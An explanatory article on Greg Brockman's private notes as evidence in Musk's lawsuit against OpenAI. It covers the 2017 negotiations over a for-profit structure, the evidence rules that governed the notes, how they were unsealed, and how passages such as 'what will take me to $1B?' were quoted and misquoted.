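# Greg Brockman's diary entries in the Musk v. OpenAI litigation

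## The lawsuit and the 2017 dispute behind it

In November 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, wrote in his private typed notes that Elon Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Musk, another co-founder and an early donor, later sued over OpenAI's move from a non-profit to a for-profit structure, and his lawyers offered the line as evidence that Brockman and others had deceived him. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in her January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

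Musk's lawyers call the notes a diary and OpenAI calls them a journal. Brockman typed the disputed passages during and after a negotiation over who would own and run OpenAI. Their meaning depends a good deal on what the participants had already told one another.

### The founders and the non-profit

Musk, Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. They had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Sutskever was a researcher who had come from Google. Altman and Musk became co-chairs, and Altman has been chief executive since 2019.

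In 2017, Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and his co-founders, and they learned some of each other's intentions through her. Descriptions of her job vary. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) calls her Musk's chief of staff and adds that she and Musk later had children together. OpenAI calls her Musk's liaison. In the January 2026 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers described her as an OpenAI board member and Musk employee. But Zilis became a member of OpenAI only in March 2019, according to allegations the same judge had summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

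The founders set up OpenAI as a non-profit called OpenAI, Inc., a charitable corporation registered in Delaware. A non-profit can pay salaries and take in more than it spends, but it has no owners, so nobody can buy a share of it or collect its profits. Musk was inconsistent about this choice. In emails of November 2015, which The Verge lists among the trial exhibits, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (the tax code's label for a charity) but also suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better. A year later he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the non-profit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

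By 2017 the founders were discussing a "b-corp", their shorthand for a benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Such a company can pay profits to its shareholders and raise money by selling shares, which made it attractive to a laboratory short of cash. But shares usually carry votes too, so the founders faced the question of who would own OpenAI, which had not come up while it had no owners.

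### Why donations looked too small

OpenAI announced at its launch that donors had committed $1 billion. It received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to its motion for summary judgment (OpenAI, 2025), a request for a ruling without trial that a judge can grant only when no important fact is in real dispute. Musk gave about $38 million of that, or about 29%. His gifts included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. The January 2026 ruling settled on the $38 million figure; Fortune (2025) had earlier put his giving at around $45 million.

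The pressure on this budget came from computing. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published emails from the summer of 2017 in which Sutskever explained to Musk that a large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but not bigger ones, so a university group could still compete with Google. New methods now let hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) work together on one experiment, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster worth having was 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and even the simplified one-against-one version took more than a thousand processor cores per experiment.

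On 12 July 2017 Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000. The extra machines would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the following year. That was less than the $20 million a year that Musk's quarterly gifts came to, but salaries had to come out of the same money. Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and the founders could not see donors covering that growth. He thought it possible to build AGI with "less than $10B in hardware". Ten billion dollars is about 75 times all the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020.

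OpenAI was a defendant when it chose which emails to publish. Its selection hardly matters to whether the founders worried about capital, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated that worry as an undisputed fact.

### The talks on a for-profit company

Musk was involved in the move towards a for-profit from the start. After a meeting on 13 July 2017, Brockman texted Zilis that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the non-profit had definitely been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to be a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unspecified later date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk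 wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

The founders then negotiated terms for about six weeks, and control was the hard part. Later in August, Zilis sent Musk a summary of a meeting with Brockman and Sutskever. According to The Verge, the two men would accept Musk having more control if he put in more time, or less control if he put in less, but not more control for less time. They would accept Musk being in charge for the first two or three years, but wanted an "ironclad" guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI after that. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

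Musk was also withholding money by then. In August, Jared Birchall, who managed his finances, told Musk that he had not sent the usual $5 million for the quarter and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk said yes.

In September Musk asked to be chief executive, to own a little over half of the shares, and to appoint four directors, with three seats for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people and his four appointees would end up with a quarter of the votes. But his appointees would have held a majority of the first seven seats, and under his rules a new director needed the consent of all but one of the sitting directors. They could therefore have blocked the growth that was supposed to dilute them. Musk thought this would matter little in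 practice, since in his experience sensible boards almost never come down to a decisive vote.

Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on "the OpenAI B Corp", and on 15 September his staff registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The two sides have since disagreed about how to describe his position that month. In the January 2026 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had insisted throughout that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". The phrase comes from notes of a September call, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of them. In the longer version, Musk asks how OpenAI could stop being a non-profit and become a b-corp, an ordinary company or something similar, while staying "essentially" philanthropic. He adds that he would not shut the non-profit down and that it should still exist in some form.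 So Musk insisted on a charitable aim, but in early September 2017 he did not insist that OpenAI be only a non-profit.

### Musk's ultimatum and departure

The deal collapsed on 20 September 2017, when Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email, signed by himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". The two wrote that they very much wanted to work with Musk and would give up equity and personal control to do it, but that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they no longer believed he would give it up. They cited his insistence on being chief executive even though he had told them he hated being one. They also questioned Altman, writing that his reasons for wanting the chief executive's title had kept changing.

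Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. In a second message, he said he was not pressing them to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

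That email is central to the later lawsuit. Until 20 September Musk had been negotiating for a for-profit company that he would control, and OpenAI's defence relies heavily on this. From that day he offered to support only a non-profit. His fraud claim concerned what Altman and Brockman told him afterwards, when both sent word that they were willing to continue with the non-profit.

The founders did not then agree on long-term funding. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as "its cash cow", but according to OpenAI, its team did not want to work at Tesla. The founders also considered selling a new digital currency to raise money. Musk rejected that idea in an email at the end of January 2018, warning that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that OpenAI needed either far larger donations and a stronger board, or a big expansion of AI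 work at Tesla, or both.

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 (OpenAI's lawyers give the 21st as the effective date). According to OpenAI, he told staff in a farewell meeting to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. He agreed to keep donating and advising, and paid just under $10 million more, all of it for office space.

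### The lawsuit

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took large investments from Microsoft. Musk started a competing AI company, xAI, in March 2023. He first sued in state court on 29 February 2024, and withdrew that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it. On 5 August 2024 he filed a new suit in federal court in Northern California, Musk v. Altman, No. 4:24-cv-04722.

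By November 2024 the complaint had grown to 26 claims, with xAI and Zilis as additional plaintiffs and Microsoft among the defendants. It mainly alleged that Altman and Brockman had used Musk's fears about AI to get millions in donations from him, knowing he gave on condition that OpenAI use the money charitably, and had then built a business with it. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit the work of "a frustrated commercial competitor".

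Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case ran, to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit or transferring its important assets. It would also have barred OpenAI from doing business with companies in which the defendants had a material financial interest, and from making deals that kept investors away from its rivals. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025 but offered a fast trial on the core claims. She later dismissed many of the other claims, including breach of an express contract and racketeering, and postponed the competition-law claims to a second phase.

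Four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were left when she ruled in January 2026:

- Fraud is a knowingly false statement, made so that someone will rely on it, which that person reasonably relies on and is harmed by. In California a promise counts as a false statement if the speaker never meant to keep it.
- Constructive fraud is a harmful act or concealment by someone who owes the victim a special duty of trust.
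- Breach of charitable trust is the use of assets given for a charitable purpose for something else.
- Unjust enrichment means that a defendant kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to another.

Brockman's notes are more relevant to the fraud claim than to the charitable trust claim. Fraud depends on what a speaker privately knew and intended, and a private note is about the most direct evidence of that. The charitable trust claim depended first on the terms Musk attached to his gifts, and he had made most of those gifts before the autumn of 2017. A note from that November can show what Brockman wanted to do with OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence of what Musk and his co-founders had agreed when Musk gave the money.

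Musk then dropped his fraud claims, which the notes fitted best, as *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported two days before jury selection on 27 April 2026. *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a filing in which his lawyers wrote that they wanted to "streamline the case" and that the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims related most directly to his goal of holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. The judge had raised a concern that Musk would use the trial to enrich himself. Musk answered that he would seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled, according to *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (MLex, 2026). The trial ended on 18 May 2026, when an advisory jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing and the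 judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026).

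## How the notes became public

The public learned of Brockman's notes in January 2026, about 17 months after Musk filed his federal suit. Musk's lawyers already had the notes and had questioned Brockman under oath about particular passages.

### What Brockman wrote, and how

*The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Cohen, reports that Brockman has kept the notes since 2010, when he was deciding what to study at college. He types them on a laptop and meant them only for himself. He kept writing them as an early employee of the payments company Stripe and then at OpenAI. He testified that he wrote when he had a decision to think through or when something very important happened.

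Accounts of the notes' length differ. Cohen writes that Musk's lawyers had hundreds of pages. Brockman estimated in his testimony that there were about 100, according to *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court Amid Musk's Lawsuit*, a rewrite of an Ars Technica report on the trial. By either count, the disputed passages from 2017 are a small part of the notes.

The notes mix records of meetings with private reflection, often on the same page. In the November entry, Brockman first records a conversation with Altman and Sutskever line by line, with each speaker's name in front. He then moves to a breakfast with Sutskever, and after that to his own worries about Musk. The words "policy gradients", a machine-learning method, appear on their own line with no visible connection to the text around them. Further down, Brockman records Musk's side of a conversation in the first person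 without quotation marks, including Musk's boast about being very good at getting people to part with their money. When OpenAI published extracts in January 2026, it coloured Musk's lines purple so that readers could tell them apart.

Brockman testified that he sometimes wrote down other people's views to absorb them, and copied in text and Signal messages, so entries can seem to contradict themselves. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but the November entry supports his claim that the notes include other people's views. A sentence taken from them could therefore be Brockman's settled view or someone else's argument that he was trying out.

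Brockman also testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in the notes in 2023, but did not say why. The notes therefore cannot show what he thought of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, which Musk wanted the court to undo.

### Diary, journal or "electronic notes"

By the time of the trial, the choice of what to call Brockman's notes had become partisan. One of Musk's lawyers corrected himself mid-question: "Let me go back to your diary -- your journal, excuse me." Fortune (2026) joked that "personal notes" turned into a "diary" if you were on Musk's team. "Diary" suggests confessions, whereas people keep journals for many purposes, including work. Judge Gonzalez Rogers used neither word in the passage of her January ruling that ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces, referring instead to Brockman's "electronic notes".

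Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York used a fourth name when they asked for Brockman's "notebook". Their lawyers at Susman Godfrey (2026) described it as where he recorded notes about his work. OpenAI called it a "personal journal" when it refused the request, so each side used a description that suited its position.

*The OpenAI trial and the end of 'informal' communications* (Rubinowitz, 2026), a column for lawyers, wrongly calls the journal handwritten. The notes are also easy to confuse with the "Brockman memo", which is about Brockman but was not written by him. OpenAI's board reviewed that memo before firing Altman in November 2023, and Gonzalez Rogers ordered Sutskever to hand it over, as MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reported.

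### Why a private note counts as evidence

The same rules determine whether a court can see the notes, whichever of these labels is used. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a party can demand any document that bears on a claim or defence. The main exceptions are privileged documents and those that would be disproportionately burdensome to produce. Privilege protects certain confidential communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer, but a diary isn't privileged just because its writer meant to keep it private.

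In the New York case, OpenAI's privacy objection was not enough to block access to the journal. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs said they first learned of the notebook when the California court unsealed documents. They asked for the relevant portions on 30 January. OpenAI objected on 4 February, calling the demand a "severe invasion of privacy", although excerpts were already public (Atkins, *OpenAI Rips Bid For Exec's Personal Journal In IP Litigation*, 2026). On 9 March Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of the journal, with her full reasons to follow (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

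A court may refuse to admit a document even after a party has obtained it. The usual obstacle for old writings is the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a spoken or written statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that it is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side had no chance to cross-examine the person who made the statement.

Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statements are not hearsay when the opposing party offers them. Brockman was a defendant, so Musk could use Brockman's words against him. The reasoning is that Brockman did not need a chance to cross-examine himself and could testify to explain what he meant. The rule applies even though he wrote only for himself, and even if the words seemed harmless to him at the time. It also covers an employee's statements about matters within the job, which gave Musk's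 lawyers a way to use the notes against OpenAI as well.

But Rule 801(d)(2) works in one direction only. OpenAI could not rely on it to put in the passages that helped Brockman, and needed other rules for those:

- Rule 803(3) admits a statement of what the writer was thinking, feeling or intending at the time, whichever side offers it. It would cover Brockman's note of what he wanted in November 2017. It would not cover his account of what Musk had said at a meeting, because that is a memory of an event.
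- Rule 106, the completeness rule, applies when one side introduces part of a document. The other side can then insist that the jury hear any other part that in fairness belongs with it. Since an amendment in December 2023, it can do so even if the extra part would otherwise be hearsay.

Rule 106 matters most here because OpenAI's main complaint was that Musk had quoted fragments. To introduce other passages under the rule, OpenAI would have had to show that each one changed or explained the passage Musk was using.

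OpenAI does not seem to have tried hard to keep the notes out of evidence. Before the trial it filed two motions in limine, which are requests to exclude evidence before a jury hears it, but neither targeted the notes. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), one concerned testimony by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and the other news articles and social media posts. OpenAI could still have objected to particular passages at trial, but the law gave it little reason to expect the court to exclude the notes entirely.

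In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers excluded a series of public posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained his reasons for leaving. The posts were hearsay because he was not a defendant and no longer worked at OpenAI, and the judge found that Musk had no relevant use for them that avoided the hearsay rule.

Prosecutors used similar material in the case against Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cohen recounts that they obtained his top lieutenant's journal and her running list of "Things Sam Is Freaking Out About". They also obtained a list Bankman-Fried had written to himself, which he described at the top as random and probably bad ideas and marked "CONFIDENTIAL", though that label does not create a privilege. The list had the same legal status as Brockman's notes because it was a defendant's own statement. Prosecutors needed some further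 basis for using the lieutenant's papers against Bankman-Fried, since those were another person's words.

### From sealed filings to posts on X

Before anyone outside the case could read the notes, OpenAI's side had to give them to Musk's lawyers, one of the parties had to file pages with the court, and the court had to open the filing to the public. News reports sometimes don't distinguish between these steps.

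Musk's lawyers obtained the notes during discovery and questioned Brockman at a deposition in 2025. On 17 October that year, OpenAI moved for summary judgment, arguing that there was "no evidence" that Musk's co-founders had misled him in 2017. Readers of the public copy had little evidence to check this claim against, because OpenAI's lawyers had blacked out most of the account of the 2017 negotiations and large parts of Musk's testimony.

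In the Northern District of California, a party that wants to keep material confidential normally files a redacted copy for the public and asks the judge to keep the full copy under seal, or closed to the public. Musk's company X Corp. did this when a court required it to disclose who owned its parent. In June 2023 the judge allowed the sealing, on condition that the opposing lawyers received the full version and kept it confidential (*Anoke v. Twitter Order* (2024)). Outsiders can also object to sealing, as the journalist Jacob Silverman did in another case against X Corp. He argued in his *Notice of Motion and Motion of Non-Party Jacob Silverman to Intervene* (2024) that the public has a right of access to such papers.

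Exhibits to a summary judgment motion are especially hard to keep sealed, because a judge might decide the whole case on them. In the federal courts of the western states, a party must give "compelling reasons" to seal such an exhibit, and embarrassment normally doesn't qualify. Once the notes became part of the summary judgment dispute, much of what the lawyers had quoted from them was likely to become public.

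It is unclear who filed the notes first. *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court* states that OpenAI submitted them under seal in October 2025. Cohen writes that Musk's lawyers revealed in January that they had them. Both could be true, since a sealed filing would not have made the notes public. The copy that Gonzalez Rogers used probably came from Musk. She cited it as Exhibit 43 to a declaration by a person named Hawes, and Musk's brief cited the notes by the same number, while OpenAI had attached its October exhibits to a different declaration. OpenAI could still have filed the notes earlier.

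Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on 7 January 2026. She said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit, but she did not formally rule that day (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026)). Eslinger's *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (2026) quotes her as saying of the fraud claim, "There's plenty of evidence". She issued a written ruling in mid-January that quoted the notes.

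The notes spread quickly after that. On 16 January people were sharing pages from the court file on X, and Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, published highlights from thousands of pages of unsealed evidence. OpenAI posted its reply the same day, quoting much more of the November entry than Musk's brief had. Two days later ChatGPT Is Eating the World still described the diary as under seal. But Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, reported on 20 January that newly unsealed documents included passages from the diary and Brockman's deposition about it. Most likely, the court had unsealed some filings and exhibits while the rest of the notes stayed sealed.

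Of the versions published that month, OpenAI's post has the fullest text of the November entry, so it is the best source for checking shorter quotations. However, OpenAI is a defendant and chose which passages to include, and the text has at least one cut in the middle. The entry became Exhibit 161 at trial, so references to Exhibits 43 and 161 are to the same notes.

### Misquotations

The most serious error reverses Brockman's meaning. In OpenAI's text, he writes that he and Sutskever want the b-corp and would like to return to their research, "but it's not super clear how we get there". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* (2026) printed this as "it's super clear how we get there". Omitting the "not" makes Brockman seem to have a plan ready, when he had a preference but no plan. The difference is significant because Musk had to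 show what his co-founders intended.

OpenAI's version is almost certainly right, even though OpenAI had a motive to prefer it. The word "but" makes little sense unless Brockman wanted to get back to work and did not see how. Tom's Hardware may not have introduced the mistake, because it was working from court pages on X. It also printed "don't want to say" where OpenAI has "don't wanna say", and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes the same tidier wording from the ruling. So somebody at the court may have retyped the passage and dropped the "not".

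Tom's Hardware also gave the line a different setting. Its bracketed note places the line after a meeting with Musk to reaffirm OpenAI's commitment to the non-profit, which makes it look as though Brockman gave Musk an assurance and then wrote the opposite. In OpenAI's text, the line comes under the heading for the breakfast with Sutskever, and Musk's own brief also placed it after a meeting with Sutskever.

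Other changes to the wording are smaller. Tom's Hardware quotes Brockman as asking what "would" take him to $1 billion, while Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes the word as "will". Musk's brief, as OpenAI reproduces it, ended the sentence about not being honest with Musk at "for profit" and left out Brockman's next words, "just without him". Gonzalez Rogers included those words when she quoted the sentence in her ruling.

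*OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court* describes Musk's lawyers as alleging that Brockman discussed "stealing a charity", with the phrase in quotation marks. That phrase is Musk's slogan for the case. In the published extracts, Brockman wrote "steal the non-profit", and he was saying that doing so would be wrong.

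## The question "what will take me to $1B?"

In September 2017, during the dispute over who would control OpenAI, Brockman wrote in his diary, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and added that "we truly have a chance to make this happen". Then he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted the passage in her January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw reproduces.

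The judge's quotation then skips some text and resumes with Brockman writing that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": "our ability to choose", although "maybe we could overrule him", and "the economics". Brockman was therefore weighing control as well as money, and he listed control first. Some reports from the trial quoted only the question about money, which makes money sound like his only concern.

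### The date

News reports differ on when Brockman wrote the question. Local News Matters, which covered the trial from the courtroom, places it in August 2017, among entries about whether a for-profit or a non-profit path would be better. Cohen describes an August entry that weighs money against a mission to benefit humanity and a separate September entry about the situation with Musk. Local News Matters may have merged the two. The judge's September date is the safest because she cited the document itself, which was Exhibit 46 before trial, and Brockman's deposition.

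She did not give the day, which matters because "Elon's terms" changed on 20 September, when Musk withdrew his for-profit proposal and offered to support only a non-profit.

The remark about overruling Musk fits the earlier period. According to Zilis's summary, which The Verge lists among the exhibits, Brockman and Sutskever wondered in August about "some sort of creative overrule position" in case everyone else disagreed with Musk. But "the economics" fits the later period at least as well, because a commitment to the non-profit would have left Brockman with no shares. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) also points to a later date, reporting that Brockman asked the question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit.

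The later date is much worse for Brockman. If he wrote the entry before 20 September, he would have been comparing a for-profit company under Musk with one without him, and he had not yet given the assurances that Musk later sued over. If he wrote it after that date, he would have been thinking about leaving Musk and getting rich within days of saying he would like to continue with the non-profit. The published evidence does not establish which date is correct.

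### The bargaining over shares

OpenAI had no shares to give its founders, so some of their early rewards came from one another. Brockman's initial pay was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's private wealth, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He and Altman told Musk about it in 2017, when Musk asked. That July, Musk offered Brockman, Sutskever and some colleagues Tesla Model 3 cars that the public could not yet buy, to thank them for their work. OpenAI later acknowledged a gift of four Tesla sedans worth around $250,000 in total.

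Shares in a new company could be worth far more than that. In August, Musk invited his three co-founders to discuss OpenAI's "next step" at a "haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco. Zilis reported that month that Brockman was fairly set on an equal split of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise well over $100 million initially, because they feared the data centre alone would cost that much. Zilis also told Birchall that Brockman "100% doesn't want to run it".

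OpenAI says Musk told the other founders that he needed and deserved a majority stake, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. PBS reported that at trial he again said growth would have diluted his majority stake and his control of the board. Sutskever had suggested three board seats for Musk and one for each of the other three founders, who together could have blocked Musk but not overruled him.

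In September, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a share table that gave 51.20% to Musk and 11.01% each to themselves and Altman, leaving 15.77% for employees. In another email that month, they asked Musk to approve a share table and discussed how much each founder could invest. Sutskever could put in more than $2.5 million if the others lent him money against stock he owned. Musk replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this."

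The 11.01% figure gives a rough answer to Brockman's question. A stake of that size is worth $1 billion when the whole company is worth about $9.1 billion. If the four founders had split their combined 84.23% equally, each would have held about 21%, and a company worth about $4.7 billion would have been enough. New investors would have diluted everyone's stake. If they had bought a fifth of the company, Brockman's share would have fallen to 8.8% and the required value would have risen to about $11.4 billion. OpenAI was far from any of these valuations in 2017, when it took in only about $33 million, mostly in gifts.

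Musk's $80 billion figure implied a much bigger company. If all of it had come from a 51.20% stake, OpenAI would have had to be worth about $156 billion, and Brockman's 11.01% would have been worth about $17 billion. So the for-profit company Musk was himself negotiating could have made Brockman a billionaire many times over.

### Molo's questions

Musk's lawyers read the passage as evidence that OpenAI's leaders changed its structure to make themselves rich. After the January ruling, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff wrote that the leaders had made false assurances to Musk "in favor of their personal self-enrichment", Bloomberg Law reported. At trial, Musk's side contrasted Brockman's wealth with the statement in OpenAI's founding documents that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", according to The Information.

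Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman on 4 May 2026 and first asked what he owned. Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not invested any of his own money. He had received a significant stake when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. Newsday (2026) reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when he testified, so he owned about 3.5% of it, less than a third of the percentage in the 2017 draft.

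Molo got Brockman to confirm that he owed fiduciary duties to the non-profit, which required him to put its interests ahead of his own. Molo pointed out that Brockman had ended up with $30 billion, not $1 billion, and asked, "Why not donate that $29 billion to the OpenAI nonprofit?" Brockman replied that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company since Musk left. When Molo asked whether he had given the $29 billion back, Brockman struggled to answer directly but conceded that he had not. Local News Matters called this Molo's strongest moment.

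Molo also brought up $100,000 that Brockman had promised OpenAI when it was starting out and never paid. He asked several times whether Brockman's conduct made him "morally bankrupt", a phrase from the November entry, and Brockman said he didn't think so. Brockman had already admitted in his deposition that he never made the donation, which he had mentioned in an email asking other people for money. He did not believe that Altman had given the $10 million listed in the email either, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026).

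The $29 billion question is weak evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2017. He asked in his diary how to reach $1 billion, and nothing in the quoted passage suggests that he saw that amount as a limit or meant to give away anything above it. The $29 billion question is more relevant to the unjust enrichment claim.

Brockman answered partly by pointing to how well the non-profit had done. It owns 27% of OpenAI, and employees together own about 25%. WIRED reported that he valued the non-profit's stake at more than $150 billion, and Local News Matters reported that he valued it at up to $200 billion. Either amount is far more than donors ever gave, but the value of the non-profit's stake doesn't show that Brockman's own share was fair.

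### Brockman's explanation

OpenAI's long public reply to Musk in January did not address this passage, as Tom's Hardware noted, so the main defence comes from Brockman. He called his writing style "chain of thought", which is like thinking aloud. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that he described his reflections as an attempt to work out whether he would be satisfied with his work life. He also testified that a billion dollars would have made the effort worthwhile.

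Brockman's 2025 deposition is more revealing. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes the exchange about the $1 billion line. Brockman said that if OpenAI was going to create a for-profit company, he had started to think about what financial reward would motivate him, as a "secondary consideration". His primary consideration was whether they could pursue and achieve the mission. Asked how important the secondary one was, he said it "definitely mattered". When the lawyer asked whether he had aspired to be a billionaire, he repeated that his primary motivation was the mission. He agreed that he had been motivated by "potentially getting to $1 billion" only after a further question.

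Brockman accepted in his deposition that he wanted the money himself, so he can't dismiss the line as someone else's view that he was trying out. The two sides mainly disagree about how much that wish influenced him. His habit of thinking aloud may explain why he wrote a question rather than a plan. But he also wrote in November that "it would be nice to be making the billions", so it wasn't a passing thought.

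### Motive and promises

Brockman's claim that he put the mission first is hard to test, because he made it eight years later as a defendant. His behaviour in September 2017 partly supports it. If he had cared only about money, he could have settled for about 11% of a company run by Musk. Instead, he and Sutskever objected to Musk's control in their "Honest Thoughts" email and offered to give up their equity. But if "Elon's terms" meant the for-profit deal, Brockman privately thought it would ruin the economics, and he may have expected to do better without Musk. His objection is good evidence that he cared about control, but it doesn't show that he was indifferent to money.

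The order of events makes it unlikely that greed alone started the change of structure. The cost of computing had already led the founders to discuss a for-profit company in July 2017, and OpenAI would have needed the capital even if Brockman had wanted nothing for himself. But the passage is strong evidence that he also had a selfish reason, and it gave jurors grounds to be sceptical when he talked about the mission.

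Brockman's question is much weaker evidence about the other founders than about him. Altman emailed Musk in August 2018 that he did not currently plan to take any equity in the new for-profit company and was "not doing this for the money anyway". Altman had an obvious reason to tell Musk this, but Musk's lawyers could not rebut the claim with a note about what Brockman wanted.

The quoted passage also does not mention a promise to Musk. Brockman could not own part of a non-profit, so wanting a billion dollars gave him a reason to break any promise to keep OpenAI one. But it does not show that he made such a promise, or what its terms were. Brunson, a law professor whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, thought the fraud theory would be hard to sustain unless OpenAI had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Brunson also pointed out that the non-profit still exists and benefits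 from the subsidiary's growth.

Timing was also a problem for Musk. Brunson told Fortune that a donor who alleges fraud must prove that someone lied to him when he donated. By September 2017, Musk had already given most of the money he would give OpenAI and was withholding his quarterly gift. Even if Brockman lied to him late that month, OpenAI seems to have gained little from Musk through the lie beyond office rent and the four cars.

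## The conclusion "we truly want the b-corp"

By 6 November 2017, almost seven weeks after Musk ended the talks on a for-profit company, his co-founders still had no way to pay for the computers they wanted, and Musk was looking to Tesla. In the text of the November entry that OpenAI published, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discuss what to say to him. Altman suggested telling Musk that they wanted to do OpenAI and that he was welcome to work on AI inside Tesla, though they should "revisit" this if the two efforts became "weirdly competitive". Sutskever did not want Tesla to be OpenAI's only strategy. Brockman asked why they should accept a similar effort at Tesla, and Altman replied that it wouldn't work. Altman still hoped Musk would stay on board and "not go to war".

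They also discussed OpenAI's own structure. Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone". He had "some pref for b-corp" but said he "can be made happy in the non-profit world". Altman cared most about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated, and said that if the non-profit wasn't going to make them happy, "let's figure out the b-corp". He would have preferred to keep Musk involved, but described his own views as weakly held and much less important than making the two of them happy.

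Brockman then wrote, under a heading for a breakfast with Sutskever, that their "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He added that they wanted to get back to work, and that it was "not super clear how we get there".

### How Musk's lawyers used the sentence

In their brief opposing summary judgment, Musk's lawyers wrote that his co-founders "secretly had other plans" and quoted Brockman as writing "we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp". The inserted word is accurate, but ending the quotation there is harder to defend. Brockman immediately went on to write that he didn't know how to get a b-corp, which weakens the claim that he was describing a plan. Judge Gonzalez Rogers included those words when she quoted the passage in her January 2026 ruling.

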